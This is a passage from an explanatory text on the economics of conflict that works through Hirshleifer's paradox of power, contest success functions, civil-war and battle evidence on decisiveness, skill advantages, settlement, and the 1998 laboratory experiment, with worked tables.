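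The loser of a battle may also be able to retreat and raise new troops. Hirshleifer mentioned refuges and the victor's fatigue as reasons why a defeated side need not lose everything. He added that finding and extracting all the spoils takes effort even when no one resists. A side that wins every battle may therefore collect much less than all of the income.

Repetition can also have the opposite effect, making a war more decisive than its individual battles because luck averages out. If the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning each battle, and the war goes to whoever wins most of nine independent battles, its chance of winning the war is 73%. Which effect is larger depends on whether battles add up or the weaker side can avoid, delay and recover from them.

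In *Vote or Fight?*, Levine, Martinelli and Stoelinga (2021) examined the outcomes of whole civil wars, using 123 observations of wars for control of the central government from data that begin in 1815. They compared the largest forces each side fielded, counting each government soldier as three to allow for better training and equipment. On average, the weaker side had 29% of the stronger side's force and won 28% of the time. Where the stronger side had an advantage of around 30 to 1, they estimate that the weaker side still had about a 7% chance of winning.

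These results are far from what a high m predicts. At m = 4, a side outnumbered 30 to 1 would win less than once in 800,000 wars, while at m = 0.7 it would win about 8% of the time. An m of 0.7 also comes close to a straight line that Levine and colleagues fitted to all the observations. Their line gives the weaker side a chance of roughly 38% when it has half its rival's force and 26% when it has a quarter, compared with 38% and 27% at m = 0.7. This value of m is a rough conversion of their results, not their own estimate. The line is itself imprecise, since at equal force it gives the nominally weaker side a 63% chance instead of 50%.

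Levine and colleagues interpret the data differently. In their model, a little more force makes the most difference when the two sides are close, as it does when m is high, but even a badly outnumbered side keeps some fixed chance of winning. Their data are consistent with this but support it only weakly. If a very rich contender's rival always keeps a 7% chance of taking the whole income, the ratio of their average incomes can never exceed 93 to 7, or about 13 to 1, however much force the richer side adds. Any larger initial lead would erode, even if conflict between near-equals were extremely decisive.

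### Why the estimates are fragile

Levine and colleagues made several choices that affect their results. They gave government soldiers a weight of three, based on Dupuy's estimate of how German troops compared with Russian troops in 1941, a setting very different from most civil wars. They counted wars that neither side won as government victories. They also divided wars lasting more than five years into five-year periods and counted every period before the last as a government victory. Because governments usually had the larger force, these last two choices tend to make the stronger side look more successful, so civil wars may be even less decisive than estimated.

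Data from wars that were fought may also understate how much force matters. A rebel group that knows it is weak may never start fighting, and the outnumbered groups that do fight may win through advantages that a count of soldiers misses. Levine and colleagues assume that the chance events that decide a war are independent of the decision to fight, but they acknowledge that this assumption would fail if the sides had private information about who was likely to win.

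Battle data have a related problem, because commanders choose how many soldiers to send and know things about their own troops that historians do not. If they send more when the troops are poor, large armies will lose more often than their size would suggest, and the estimate of m will be too low. Jia and Skaperdas add that how a battle is going also affects how many troops each side commits. A side that is clearly winning may withdraw troops for use elsewhere, and one that is clearly losing may stop sending them. Jia and Skaperdas expect this to happen less in large battles than in small ones.

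Much of the battle evidence also rests on judgements made after the battles. The data Dupuy's organisation assembled include ratings of morale, leadership and initiative by military historians who already knew who had won. Jia and Skaperdas report that Dan Reiter and Allan Stam defended these ratings because severe hindsight bias would have made them correlate very strongly with victory, and Reiter and Stam found only a few significant correlations. This is some reassurance about the leadership and morale ratings, but combat power is calculated separately and may still depend on the result it is supposed to explain.

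There is also no reason to expect m to be the same for all of modern warfare. Rotte and Schmidt divide the time since 1600 into seven periods of military technology, and a value of m averaged over all seven might not fit any of them. Hwang's two samples come from different periods.

Finally, m is defined only within the ratio formula, and the data may follow a different one. Hwang tested this on the seventeenth-century battles with a more general formula, in which one parameter equals 0 if success depends on the difference between forces and 1 if it depends on their ratio. The estimate was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, which favours the ratio. Hwang could not run the same test on the Second World War data, which produced the one published estimate of m above 3, because they give only the ratio of combat power and not the amount on each side.

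## When the advantage is skill or intelligence

So far the stronger side's only advantage has been more resources. A side can also be stronger because it gets more out of each unit of resources, and the model has two measures of this. Productivity (a) is the income that a side gets from one unit of productive effort, and fighting quality (b) is the force that it gets from one unit of fighting effort. Good engineers might raise a country's productivity and good officers its fighting quality, while general intelligence could raise both. Greater fighting quality increases a side's share of joint income, but greater productivity usually reduces it.

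### Adding skill to the model

If the two outputs still simply add up (s = 1 and A = 1), joint income is

I = a₁E₁ + a₂E₂

and the contest success function compares the two forces after adjusting for quality:

p₁/p₂ = (b₁F₁ / b₂F₂)^m

A 1% increase in fighting effort is still a 1% increase in force, whatever b is, so the gain from the last unit of fighting effort is m × p₁ × p₂ × I / F₁, as before. The cost is different. When side 1 moves a unit of resources out of production, joint income falls by a₁ units instead of one, and side 1 would have received the fraction p₁ of them. Setting gain equal to cost for each side gives

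a₁F₁ = m × p₂ × I and a₂F₂ = m × p₁ × I

Dividing one condition by the other gives F₁/F₂ = (a₂/a₁) × (p₂/p₁). Putting this into the contest success function and collecting the shares on one side gives

p₁/p₂ = [(b₁/b₂) × (a₂/a₁)]^(m/(1 + m))

This is also the ratio of final incomes, and it holds as long as both sides still produce something. Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive the formula for sides that differ only in productivity. Hausken's *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* (2005) includes both kinds of skill, expressed as the resources needed to make a unit of output or a unit of force.

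Resources do not appear in the formula, just as they drop out of the strong form of the paradox. The split depends on comparative advantage, meaning what each side is relatively better at. Side 1 gets the larger share if its lead in fighting quality, b₁/b₂, is greater than its lead in productivity, a₁/a₂.

### Four times better at what?

Suppose that each side has 100 units of resources, m = 1, and side 2 has a productivity and fighting quality of 1. Different advantages for side 1 lead to these outcomes:

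| Side 1's advantage | Fighting effort (side 1, side 2) | Final incomes (side 1, side 2) | Ratio of final incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 1 to 1 |
| 4 times better at fighting | 33, 67 | 67, 33 | 2 to 1 |
| 4 times more productive | 42, 83 | 83, 167 | 1 to 2 |
| 3 times better at both | 33, 100 | 100, 100 | 1 to 1 |
| 4 times better at both | 31, 100 | 153, 124 | 1.24 to 1 |

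A fourfold lead in fighting quality produces only a twofold lead in income, because the weaker side puts twice as much effort into fighting. The weaker side gets a smaller share of the joint income, so it loses less when it shifts effort from production to fighting.

The weaker side's extra effort depends on the prize being something the two sides produce. Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, review contests for a prize of fixed value, where a stronger contender is more likely to win and has a higher payoff. In the simplest such contest, with m = 1 and the same cost per unit of effort for both contenders, they put in equal effort, so a contender with four times the fighting quality wins 4 to 1. In Hirshleifer's model, the weaker side's extra effort cuts that to 2 to 1.

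Side 1, the more productive side, ends up with half as much income as side 2 because it gives up more output when it fights. Each unit of effort that side 1 moves into fighting reduces its output by four units, while side 2 loses only one unit of output for the same amount of force. There is also now a much larger pool for side 2 to take from. Side 1 therefore reduces its fighting effort from 50 to 42, and side 2 raises its own from 50 to 83.

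Being three times better at both production and fighting brings side 1 no relative gain. Each unit of its resources does the work of three in either use, so it is in the same position as a side with 300 units and ordinary skills. At m = 1, conflict completely removes a wealth advantage of up to 3 to 1. If side 1 is four times better at both, its rival puts all of its resources into fighting and still can't match its force, so side 1 finishes slightly ahead.

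### The inverse relation between productivity and power

This result became one of the best known in the economics of conflict. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, Skaperdas (1992) concluded that, other things being equal, a contender has less power the more its resources are worth when valued by their marginal productivity (what one more unit would add to output). In *The Distribution of Income in the Presence of Appropriative Activities*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1997) found that various improvements in a contender's productivity reduce its share of income, but a larger initial endowment increases it.

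The finding about endowments differs from the formula above, in which resources have no effect until one side runs out of them. Garfinkel and Skaperdas trace the difference to two simplifying assumptions, that the sides don't mind risk and that neither side's output makes the other's more valuable. If either assumption fails, the side with more resources tends to get a larger share. The effect of productivity is more robust, and according to them it holds for a general class of symmetric contest success functions and for more general forms of production.

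In *Restraining the Genuine Homo Economicus*, Skaperdas illustrates the result with Robinson, who can produce only fish, and Xena, who can produce only coconuts. They have equal endowments and both want some of each good. If theft were impossible and they traded at competitive prices, whoever produced the more valuable good would be better off. If they could also turn part of their endowments into weapons, that producer would be worse off. For example, if fish are worth more at the margin, Robinson gives up more than Xena does for each weapon, so he arms less and ends up with the smaller share.

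Skaperdas sees the same pattern in history, where warriors, knights and lords consumed more than the peasants who produced the goods. These cases fit the formula but don't show which part of it explains the difference. A knight had years of training, a horse and armour, so high fighting quality could explain his income even if his productivity had no effect on it. Lords could also organise, while peasants often could not. The model leaves this out because it treats each side as a single decision-maker.

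Skaperdas also describes the inverse relation as a tendency with exceptions, since the more productive side may still have the higher income. For example, under the formula with equal resources and m = 1, a side that is twice as productive as its rival and eight times as good at fighting ends with twice its rival's income.

### A smaller share of a larger income

A side's income can rise even as its share falls. In the table, the side that becomes four times more productive raises its income from 50 to 83. Its rival's income rises much more, from 50 to 167, although the rival's abilities have not changed.

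The side that improves always gains something in this model, as long as it produces at all. If side 1's productivity rises by 1%, joint income rises by a₁R₁/(a₁R₁ + a₂R₂) per cent. Its share falls by a₁F₁/(a₁R₁ + a₂R₂) per cent, which is less because F₁ is less than R₁. The difference is

a₁E₁ / (a₁R₁ + a₂R₂) per cent

and this is its gain in income. A 1% improvement in fighting quality raises its income by the same expression with F₁ in place of E₁. A side therefore gains more from improving whichever activity it already puts more resources into.

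When the two sides start out identical and m = 1, each splits its resources equally, so small improvements in production and in fighting are worth the same to it, but large ones are not. A fourfold improvement in productivity raises its income to 83, while a fourfold improvement in fighting quality raises it only to 67. A side should prefer the improvement in productivity if it cares about its own income, and the improvement in fighting quality if it cares about being ahead of its rival.

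Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, cite a 2005 model by Gonzalez in which producers may reject a superior technology, even a free one, because it would weaken them strategically. They mention the water mill, which the Romans had by the first century AD but was not in general use until the eleventh. In the additive, one-round model, a side that wants the highest income would never turn down a free improvement in productivity. Rejection must therefore depend on something the additive model lacks, such as a concern for relative position or for later rounds of conflict. The water mill is weak evidence of strategic rejection, because a technology can spread slowly for many other reasons.

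### When the weaker side has nothing left to commit

Suppose that side 2 is fully mobilised. Its productivity no longer matters because it has no output. Side 1's productivity also drops out of the division. All of joint income is now side 1's output, a₁(R₁ − F₁), so doubling a₁ doubles both the gain from another unit of fighting effort and its cost. Side 1's condition becomes

F₁ = m × p₂ × (R₁ − F₁)

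Let k stand for (b₁R₁)/(b₂R₂), the ratio of the forces that the two sides could field if each committed everything. Let y stand for the ratio of the forces that they actually field, (b₁F₁)/(b₂R₂). The condition can then be written as

y(1 + y^m) = m(k − y)

and the ratio of final incomes is y^m. This is the equation for full mobilisation in the basic model, with k in place of the ratio of resources. Wealth and fighting quality now count only through their product, so doubling either one has the same effect on the division.

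The following table compares 8-to-1 advantages of different kinds. When the advantage is in skill, the two sides have equal resources.

| Decisiveness (m) | 8 times richer, or 8 times better at both | 8 times better at fighting | 8 times more productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 1 to 2.4 |
| 2 | 4.5 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 1 to 2.8 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 1 to 3.0 |
| 4 | 12 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 1 to 3.1 |

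Advantages in wealth and in fighting quality give different results only at m = 1, where the weaker side still has resources it could commit to fighting. From m = 2 upwards it has committed everything, and the results are identical. An 8-to-1 lead in fighting quality therefore breaks even at m = 3, just as an 8-to-1 lead in wealth does.

Breaking even means that the final ratio of incomes equals k, the initial ratio of potential force. The better fighter's income rises relative to its rival's at every m, because two sides with equal resources and productivity would have had equal incomes in peace, but it may not rise in absolute terms. With 100 units on each side and m = 1, the better fighter's income stays below the 100 it could have produced in peace, however skilled it is.

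Higher productivity alone doesn't give a side more income than its rival, even when the rival puts all its resources into fighting. With equal resources and m = 1, the less productive side does this once its rival is about 5.8 times as productive. Further increases in the rival's productivity raise both incomes in the same proportion, so the more productive side's share of total income stays at 29%.

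A side that is better at both production and fighting gains relative to its rival only once the rival has committed all its resources to fighting. Until then, the better side gets more fighting strength from each unit of resources but also gives up more production by using it to fight, and the two effects cancel out. After that, the lost production no longer affects how income is divided, but the fighting quality still does. Greater intelligence therefore improves a side's relative position if it helps with fighting more than production, or if it helps equally with both and the weaker side has nothing left to commit.

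### Skill as better force or better odds

These results treat fighting quality as a multiplier on effort, so that one skilled soldier counts as several. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues describe two other ways to represent strength, giving the stronger contender either a higher exponent in the success formula or a lower cost per unit of effort.

Skaperdas and Vaidya use yet another version, in which an advantage shifts the odds directly:

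p₁/p₂ = [ψ/(1 − ψ)] × (F₁/F₂)^m

Here ψ is side 1's chance of winning when both sides make the same effort. Skaperdas and Vaidya interpret a value above one half as superior military technology or some other built-in advantage, such as favourable geography.

At m = 1, setting ψ to 0.8 is the same as giving side 1 four times the fighting quality, since both produce odds of 4 to 1 at equal effort. At m = 4, a fourfold multiplier on force produces odds of 256 to 1 at equal effort, while a ψ of 0.8 still produces odds of 4 to 1. If the two sides have equal resources and choose their efforts freely, the ratio of their final incomes at m = 4 is about 5.5 to 1 with the multiplier but only 1.3 to 1 with a ψ of 0.8. At m = 1, the ratio is 2 to 1 in both cases.

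More decisive conflict therefore makes a skill matter more if it multiplies force and less if it shifts the odds by a fixed amount. A weapon that lets one soldier do the work of four is closer to multiplying force, while a favourable judge in a lawsuit is closer to shifting the odds. Intelligence could do either, so anyone who claims that decisive conflict favours the smarter side also needs to explain what the intelligence does.

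### Choosing which contests to fight

A critic could object that all these versions leave out much of what skilled contenders do. They avoid fights they expect to lose, and move disputes to places where their strengths count. Someone who is hopeless in a brawl may do very well in court. If skill changes which contests take place, judging it by its effect on a single contest with fixed rules could badly understate its value.

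The modeller can reply, in part, that a contest can affect how income is divided even if nobody fights. Garfinkel and Skaperdas analyse settlements in which each side's weapons determine the least it will accept, since either side can break off the talks and fight. In a 1992 article, Skaperdas likewise found that one contender can dominate another while the two cooperate. A side with four times the fighting quality might therefore collect its two-thirds of joint income without a battle. It would still have to arm, which the model counts as fighting effort.

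The rest of the reply is that choosing a contest amounts to choosing the values of a, b and m, so the model can compare the options. It might seem that a better fighter should always choose the most decisive contest available. With 100 units of resources on each side and four times its rival's fighting quality, it would get these results:

| Decisiveness (m) | Better fighter's income | Rival's income | Ratio of final incomes |
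|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82 | 52 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1 | 67 | 33 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 48 | 19 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 52 | 10 | 5.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 63 | 3 | 19 to 1 |

The better fighter's lead keeps growing as conflict becomes more decisive (as m rises), but its income is highest when conflict is least decisive, because both sides then fight less and produce more. As m rises, its income falls until m is about 2.25, where its rival runs out of resources, and then begins to rise.

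A model can also include some of these choices. Hausken lets people move between two groups until income per head is equal. They leave the more productive group for the one that fights better, and the ratio of group sizes settles at the value given by the formula for p₁/p₂. At m = 1, a group with four times its rival's fighting quality and equal productivity ends up with twice as many members.

This reply preserves the formula but makes it harder to apply. If a, b and m depend on which contest the sides are in, measurements from one contest may not carry over to another. An analyst who infers fighting quality from who won can explain any result afterwards but can't predict the next one. Dupuy's combat power has the same problem. Some skills also don't fit into a, b or m. A clever producer may hide its output, guard it with little effort or make things that are useless to a thief, none of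 which is possible when output goes into a common pool.

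## Assumptions that create or remove the paradox

Producers who hide or guard part of their output keep it out of the common pool, which weakens the paradox of power. Other assumptions can matter as much. The basic model also assumes that the two outputs add up, both sides want the same prize, only the ratio of their forces matters, they choose at the same time, and fighting destroys nothing. Changing these assumptions one at a time shows which ones the paradox depends on. Worked figures without a named source come from solving the equations.

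### Secure property

Suppose that a fraction h of each side's output is safe and only the rest goes into the common pool. Side 1's income is then

I₁ = hE₁ + (1 − h) × p₁ × (E₁ + E₂)

When side 1 moves a unit of resources from production to fighting, it loses the safe part, h, which it would have kept in full, plus its share of the exposed part. If one side had the larger force, its last unit of fighting effort would cost it more and gain it less than its rival's did, so the two sides still end up with equal force. At m = 1, each spends

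F₁ = F₂ = (1 − h)(R₁ + R₂) / 4

and the gap between their incomes is h(R₁ − R₂). The safe fraction of output is therefore also the fraction of the original gap that survives. With resources of 120 and 80, the results are:

| Safe fraction of output | Each side's fighting effort | Final incomes | Ratio of final incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 and 50 | 1 to 1 |
| One quarter | 37.5 | 67.5 and 57.5 | 1.17 to 1 |
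| One half | 25 | 85 and 65 | 1.31 to 1 |
| Three quarters | 12.5 | 102.5 and 72.5 | 1.41 to 1 |
| All | 0 | 120 and 80 | 1.5 to 1 |

The strong form holds only if no output is safe, but the weak form holds unless all of it is safe. Safe output also gives each side something to live on if it stops fighting. When half of output is safe and m is above 3, each side would do better by spending nothing on fighting than by matching its rival, so the equal-force solution is no longer an equilibrium.

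Assuming that a fixed fraction of property is safe leaves out the resources needed to protect it. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, distinguish offensive weapons from fortifications and examine the conditions for a non-aggressive equilibrium, in which nobody buys weapons and all property is secure.

A small example shows how such an equilibrium can arise. Each side first builds fortifications and then decides whether to build weapons. An attacker with G units of weapons captures the fraction wG/(H + wG) of its rival's output, E, where H is the rival's fortifications and w is the effectiveness of a unit of weapons relative to a unit of fortifications. The first unit of weapons captures about wE/H and uses up one unit of the attacker's own output, so attacking brings no net gain if H is at least wE. If w is a quarter, a side has to put a fifth of its resources into fortifications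 to deter attack. The side with 120 units uses 24 and the side with 80 uses 16. Neither attacks, and they end with 96 and 64, still a ratio of 1.5 to 1. The paradox disappears because both sides put the same share of their resources into defence.

Deterrence can still take a lot of resources. Grossman and Kim's *Predation and Accumulation* (1995) models a dynasty of producers living alongside predators. Generations that deter the predators have secure property but accumulate capital more slowly than the earlier generations that tolerated being robbed.

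Secure property helps the richer side keep its lead. It can also raise the poorer side's income, from 50 to 80 in the table. But it makes a very poor side worse off. In the 160-and-20 case at m = 1, that side's income would fall from 40 to 20 if all output were safe.

### Complementary outputs

When outputs are complementary (s above 1), a side that produces very little can add a lot to joint income with its first few units. That makes fighting expensive for the poorer side. The first-order condition for side 1 becomes

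m × p₂ / F₁ = (∂I/∂E₁) / I

where ∂I/∂E₁ is what its last unit of production adds to joint income. This is proportional to E₁ raised to the power −(s − 1)/s, so it falls as side 1 produces more. Dividing side 1's condition by side 2's gives

(F₁/F₂)^(m+1) = (E₁/E₂)^((s−1)/s)

At s = 1 the right side of the equation equals 1, so the forces are equal, as before. At any higher s, the side that produces more also has the larger force. The forces could then be equal only if both sides produced the same amount, which would require equal resources. The strong form therefore fails whenever s is above 1 and the two sides have unequal resources.

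Suppose s = 2, m = 1 and A = 1, and the sides have 68 and 13 units of resources. The richer side puts 20 units into fighting and 48 into production, and the poorer side puts in 10 and 3. The ratio of production is 16 to 1, and the ratio of fighting effort is its fourth root, 2 to 1, as the formula requires. Joint income is 75, of which the richer side gets 50 and the poorer side 25. If joint income were simply the sum of their outputs, the poorer side would put all its resources into fighting, and the ratio of incomes would be about 1.5 to 1.

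If the poorer side moved its 3 units of production into fighting, its share would rise from 33% to 39%, but joint income would fall from 75 to 48 and its own income from 25 to 19. Full mobilisation never happens when s is above 1, because the first unit of production is always worth more than the last unit of force.

Complementarity also makes it easier for conflict to widen a gap. At s = 2, small leads begin to compound once m passes about 2.7, whereas with additive outputs they vanish however high m is. At m = 4, resources of 120 and 80 lead to equal incomes with additive outputs, but to an income ratio of about 1.8 to 1 at s = 2.

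So complementarity favours the richer side in relative terms. In the 68-and-13 case, the poorer side's income is still higher than with additive outputs, at 25 instead of 19. This is partly because a higher s raises everyone's output.

### Unequal stakes

In the basic model both sides fight over the same pool and value it equally. Many real contenders do not. Suppose that the prize is fixed, that it is worth V₁ to one side and V₂ to the other, and that each side pays for its effort separately. With the ratio formula, side 1 adds effort until m × p₁ × p₂ × V₁ equals F₁, and side 2 does the same with V₂ and F₂. It follows that

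F₁/F₂ = V₁/V₂ and p₁/p₂ = (V₁/V₂)^m

Each side puts in effort in proportion to how much it values the prize. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, then at m = 1 their efforts are 64 and 16, and the first side has an 80% chance of winning. After subtracting its effort, the first side gains 256 on average, and its rival gains 4.

Wealth matters only if it limits how much a side spends, and even then the stakes can outweigh it. Suppose the side with 400 at stake has only 30 units to spend, while its rival has 100 at stake and unlimited resources. The poor side spends all 30. Its rival's best reply is to spend about 25, because a prize worth 100 doesn't justify more, and the poor side wins 55% of the time.

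The doubt about Vietnam as an example of the paradox concerns unequal stakes, since force levels alone can't show whether a poorer side fights hard because it values the prize more or because it is poor. Unequal stakes help whichever side values the prize more, and that isn't always the weaker side. A monopoly licence, for example, may be worth far more to a large firm than to a small one, in which case the large firm fights harder.

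### Ratio or difference

The ratio formula gives a side with no force nothing at all, provided that its rival has some. In his 1989 article, Hirshleifer regarded it as suited to something like an ideal battlefield, with no place to hide, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. For messier conflicts he proposed a formula in which only the difference between the two forces counts:

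p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(k(F₂ − F₁)))

Here k plays a similar role to m. A side that spends nothing still has some chance, and the curve is steepest where forces are equal.

An extra unit of effort now changes the shares by the same amount, k × p₁ × p₂, whichever side makes it. If the sides value a fixed prize differently but have the same constant cost per unit of effort, they can't both be at the point where the gain from another unit equals its cost. In Hirshleifer's example, the sides value the prize at 400 and 100, and k = 0.04. The first side spends 65.8 and the second spends nothing. Their shares are 0.933 and 0.067, and their net gains are 307.4 and 6.7. The second side's first unit of effort would return only a quarter of its cost. By giving up, it gains slightly more than the 4 it gained by fighting under the ratio formula with m = 1. If both sides valued the prize at 100, neither would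 fight and each would get 50.

Hirshleifer solved only the cases in which both sides make definite choices. In *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (2021), Ewerhart worked out the rest and proved that there is always exactly one equilibrium. It can be peace or submission, but it can also be what Ewerhart calls war or insurgency. In a war, both sides vary their effort unpredictably. In an insurgency, the stronger side keeps up a steady force, while the weaker side usually does nothing but occasionally attacks with a larger force.

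Raising the weaker side's stake in Hirshleifer's example from 100 to 150 produces an insurgency. By Ewerhart's formulas, the stronger side then holds a force of about 79, while the weaker side stays passive 81% of the time and otherwise attacks with a force of about 112. The stronger side's average net gain drops from 307 to 248, while the weaker side's barely changes. Cheaper weapons for the weaker side have the same effect as a higher stake. Ewerhart suggests the North American fur trade, which made firearms affordable for Native Americans, as a possible case, but only as an illustration, not a test of the model.

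These examples combine the difference formula with a fixed prize and unequal stakes. With a common pool and additive outputs, the poorer side does not give up. The first-order conditions become k × p₂ × I = 1 and k × p₁ × I = 1, so the shares are equal whenever both sides are producing and fighting, and the strong form survives. What changes is that the absolute size of the two sides matters as well as the ratio between them. An 8-to-1 lead in resources leads to very different results at different scales:

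| Resources | Ratio of final incomes, difference formula (k = 0.04) | Ratio of final incomes, ratio formula (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 5 | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 160 and 20 | 3.4 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 1,600 and 200 | 51 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

In the top row neither side fights, because neither has the resources to shift the odds enough to make fighting worthwhile, and they split the pool equally. In the bottom row the poorer side commits everything and still has about 100 fewer units of force than its rival, a decisive gap. The difference formula therefore helps the poorer side in small conflicts and the richer side in large ones.

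The contest formula also determines how the leading side's effort affects the value of its rival's. Under the ratio formula, more effort by the leader always makes the trailing side's next unit less effective, which Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, call suppression. At m = 1, for example, a side with a force of 20 gains 1.1 percentage points from one more unit if its rival has 40, and 0.9 points if its rival has 60. Sorokin and Matros propose a formula that also allows empowerment, in which the leader's effort makes the trailing side's effort more effective.

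Their main example is a patent race. If patents are strong, a leading firm's extra research shuts its rival out. If knowledge leaks through imitation, licensing and staff who change jobs, that research makes the rival's work more productive. When both sides know each other's costs, total effort is highest at an intermediate degree of suppression. The two players in that version have identical costs, so it can't show directly whether a rich or a poor contender gains. We can reasonably infer that suppression discourages the side that is behind, usually the poorer one, and that empowerment keeps it in the contest.

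### Who moves first

Suppression also explains why the order of moves can matter. Under the ratio formula, the favourite (the side likely to win) can discourage its rival by fighting harder, while the underdog (the side likely to lose) provokes its rival by doing so. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found that a favourite that commits first therefore makes more effort than if both sides chose at once, and that an underdog that commits first makes less.

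With the ratio formula, m = 1 and a prize worth 400 to the favourite and 100 to the underdog, the outcomes are:

| Who commits first | Favourite's effort | Underdog's effort | Favourite's net gain | Underdog's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64 | 16 | 256 | 4 |
| Favourite | 100 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Underdog | 44 | 6 | 306 | 6 |

If the favourite goes first, it puts in just enough effort to make resistance pointless. If the underdog goes first, it commits to a small effort, the favourite reduces its own effort in response, and both save resources. The favourite also prefers this order to going first, so the two might agree on it without negotiating.

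Possajennikov (2008), in *Commitment in Symmetric Contests*, proved that for a broad class of success functions, two identical contenders gain nothing by committing, and showed that commitment pays when there are more than two. *Alliances and strategic advantage in contests* (2025) adds that several attackers who move first have an advantage over a lone defender only if they decide on their arms independently.

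The order of moves makes no difference in Hirshleifer's production model, even when one side is richer, because the model still resembles the evenly matched case. In his later *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the first mover does relatively worse than the second. Wittenberg attributes the change to what the sides fight over, which in the 1995 model is the resource base rather than the income they produce from it.

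Moving first helps neither the richer nor the poorer side in the basic model. In the fixed-prize example, the favourite gains whether it moves first or second, while the underdog gains only if it moves first.

### Destruction and settlement

Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that if fighting destroys a fixed share of joint income, fighting effort does not change, because the loss reduces the gain from another unit of effort and the income given up for it in the same proportion. With resources of 120 and 80, m = 1 and a 40% loss, both sides still devote 50 to fighting, but each ends with 30 instead of 50, so the ratio of their incomes is unchanged.

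The result is different if the damage grows with the total amount of fighting. Both sides then use less force, because each unit also destroys some of what they are fighting over. They still match each other's force, but at a lower level, so a poorer side can keep up despite a wider gap in resources. This assumes that the damage falls on the pool as a whole. If the damage fell mostly on one side's cities and factories, that side would be at a disadvantage whether it was rich or poor.

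Destruction also gives the sides a reason to settle. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that a settlement removes the risk of losing everything and can avoid a wasteful division, such as one that leaves the victor with more land than its workers can farm. Bargaining models of war are meant to explain why sides fight despite such gains. This section covers only how a settlement divides the income, which depends on the rule the two sides expect to use.

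If the two sides expect to divide joint income according to their chances of winning, they arm exactly as they would for war. In the 120-and-80 case, each spends 50 on weapons and gets 50, and they save only the 40% of income that war would have destroyed. Another rule gives each side what it could expect from war and splits the saving equally. Weapons then affect the division of only 60% of the income, so each side spends just 37.5 on them and both incomes rise to 62.5. The strong form holds for starting gaps of up to 4.3 to 1 under this rule, compared with 3 to 1 under the first.

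With resources of 160 and 20, the two sides would prefer different rules. Division by chances of winning gives the richer side 80 and the poorer side 40, while an equal split of the saving gives them about 73 and 55. Both sides would do better under either rule than in a war that left them with 48 and 24.

Two nations can have room to bargain even when war destroys nothing. In the fixed-prize example from *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, the richer nation expects to gain 40 from war and the poorer one 20, out of a prize of 90. Both would do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than that, so they have 30 to bargain over, which is the amount they would have spent on fighting. If they split the 30 equally, they would get 55 and 35, and the ratio of their gains would fall from 2 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1. The poorer nation gains relative to the richer one because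 the savings are split equally; settlement by itself favours neither side.

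## Tests in the laboratory and in military budgets

The analysis so far of how two sides arm, fight or settle assumes that each side works out its best choice and makes it. Laboratory experiments can check this directly, because the experimenter sets each side's resources, the contest success function and the value of m, and observes what people do. Researchers have no such control over wars, and Abbink points out in *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict* that no two wars differ in only one variable.

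### The 1998 experiment

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer*, tested Hirshleifer's model in 24 experiments with 279 student subjects. Each subject was paired with another, received an endowment and divided it between production and fighting. Each then received a share of the pair's total output set by the ratio formula, with no lottery involved.

According to Abbink, the design had twelve treatments. Endowments ranged from equal to very unequal, m was either 1 or 4, and subjects either kept the same partner or changed partners each round. Durham and her co-authors treated choices in the sixteenth round as mature because subjects had had time to learn the game.

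The two values of m lie on either side of the threshold of 3, so the same endowments can lead to opposite predictions. If one side has 160 units and the other has 40 (illustrative figures, not the experiment's), the poorer side should put everything into fighting at both values. The richer side should put in 31% at m = 1 and 38% at m = 4. Its lead of 4 to 1 should then shrink to 1.2 to 1 at m = 1 and grow to 5.5 to 1 at m = 4.

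Abbink reports that subjects fought more at m = 4 than at m = 1, as the model predicted. The paradox appeared in both its strong and weak forms where the model predicted it, and did not appear where the model predicted that the richer side would stay rich or get richer. However, subjects generally fought somewhat less than predicted, and poorer subjects who should have committed everything according to the model usually held something back.

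### Equilibrium or cooperation

If both members of a pair had agreed to fight as little as possible, they could have put nearly all their resources into production. Durham and colleagues compared this cooperative outcome with the equilibrium and found that the observations "overwhelmingly supported" the equilibrium. Subjects departed from it mostly toward cooperation.

The comparison has to rest on effort, because final incomes can't always separate the two. In the 120-and-80 case at m = 1, the two sides end with equal incomes whether each spends the equilibrium 50 on fighting, 40 (leaving 60 apiece) or 1 (leaving 99 apiece). A little cooperation therefore leaves the strong form intact, as long as both sides reduce their fighting effort by the same amount.

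Subjects deviated more from the equilibrium when they kept the same partner. They also deviated more in the sixteenth round than over the experiment as a whole, and when one member of a pair deviated, the other tended to do so in the same direction. Durham and colleagues take this as a sign that subjects were learning to cooperate. If so, subjects were not learning to play the equilibrium more exactly as they gained experience. Sixteen rounds were too few to show how far from the equilibrium they would have settled.

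### Why the poorer subjects held back

When the model predicts that someone will put 100% into fighting, any mistake, act of kindness or moment of boredom can only lower the figure. Abbink passes on this point from the 1998 article and concludes that the theory did quite well. The point is fair, but it does not make the shortfall harmless, since its effect depends on m. Suppose that in the 160-and-40 case the richer side does what the model predicts and the poorer side commits 30 units instead of 40:

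| Decisiveness (m) | Ratio of final incomes if the poorer side commits 40 | Ratio if it commits 30 | Poorer side's loss of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 8% |
| 4 | 5.5 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 61% |

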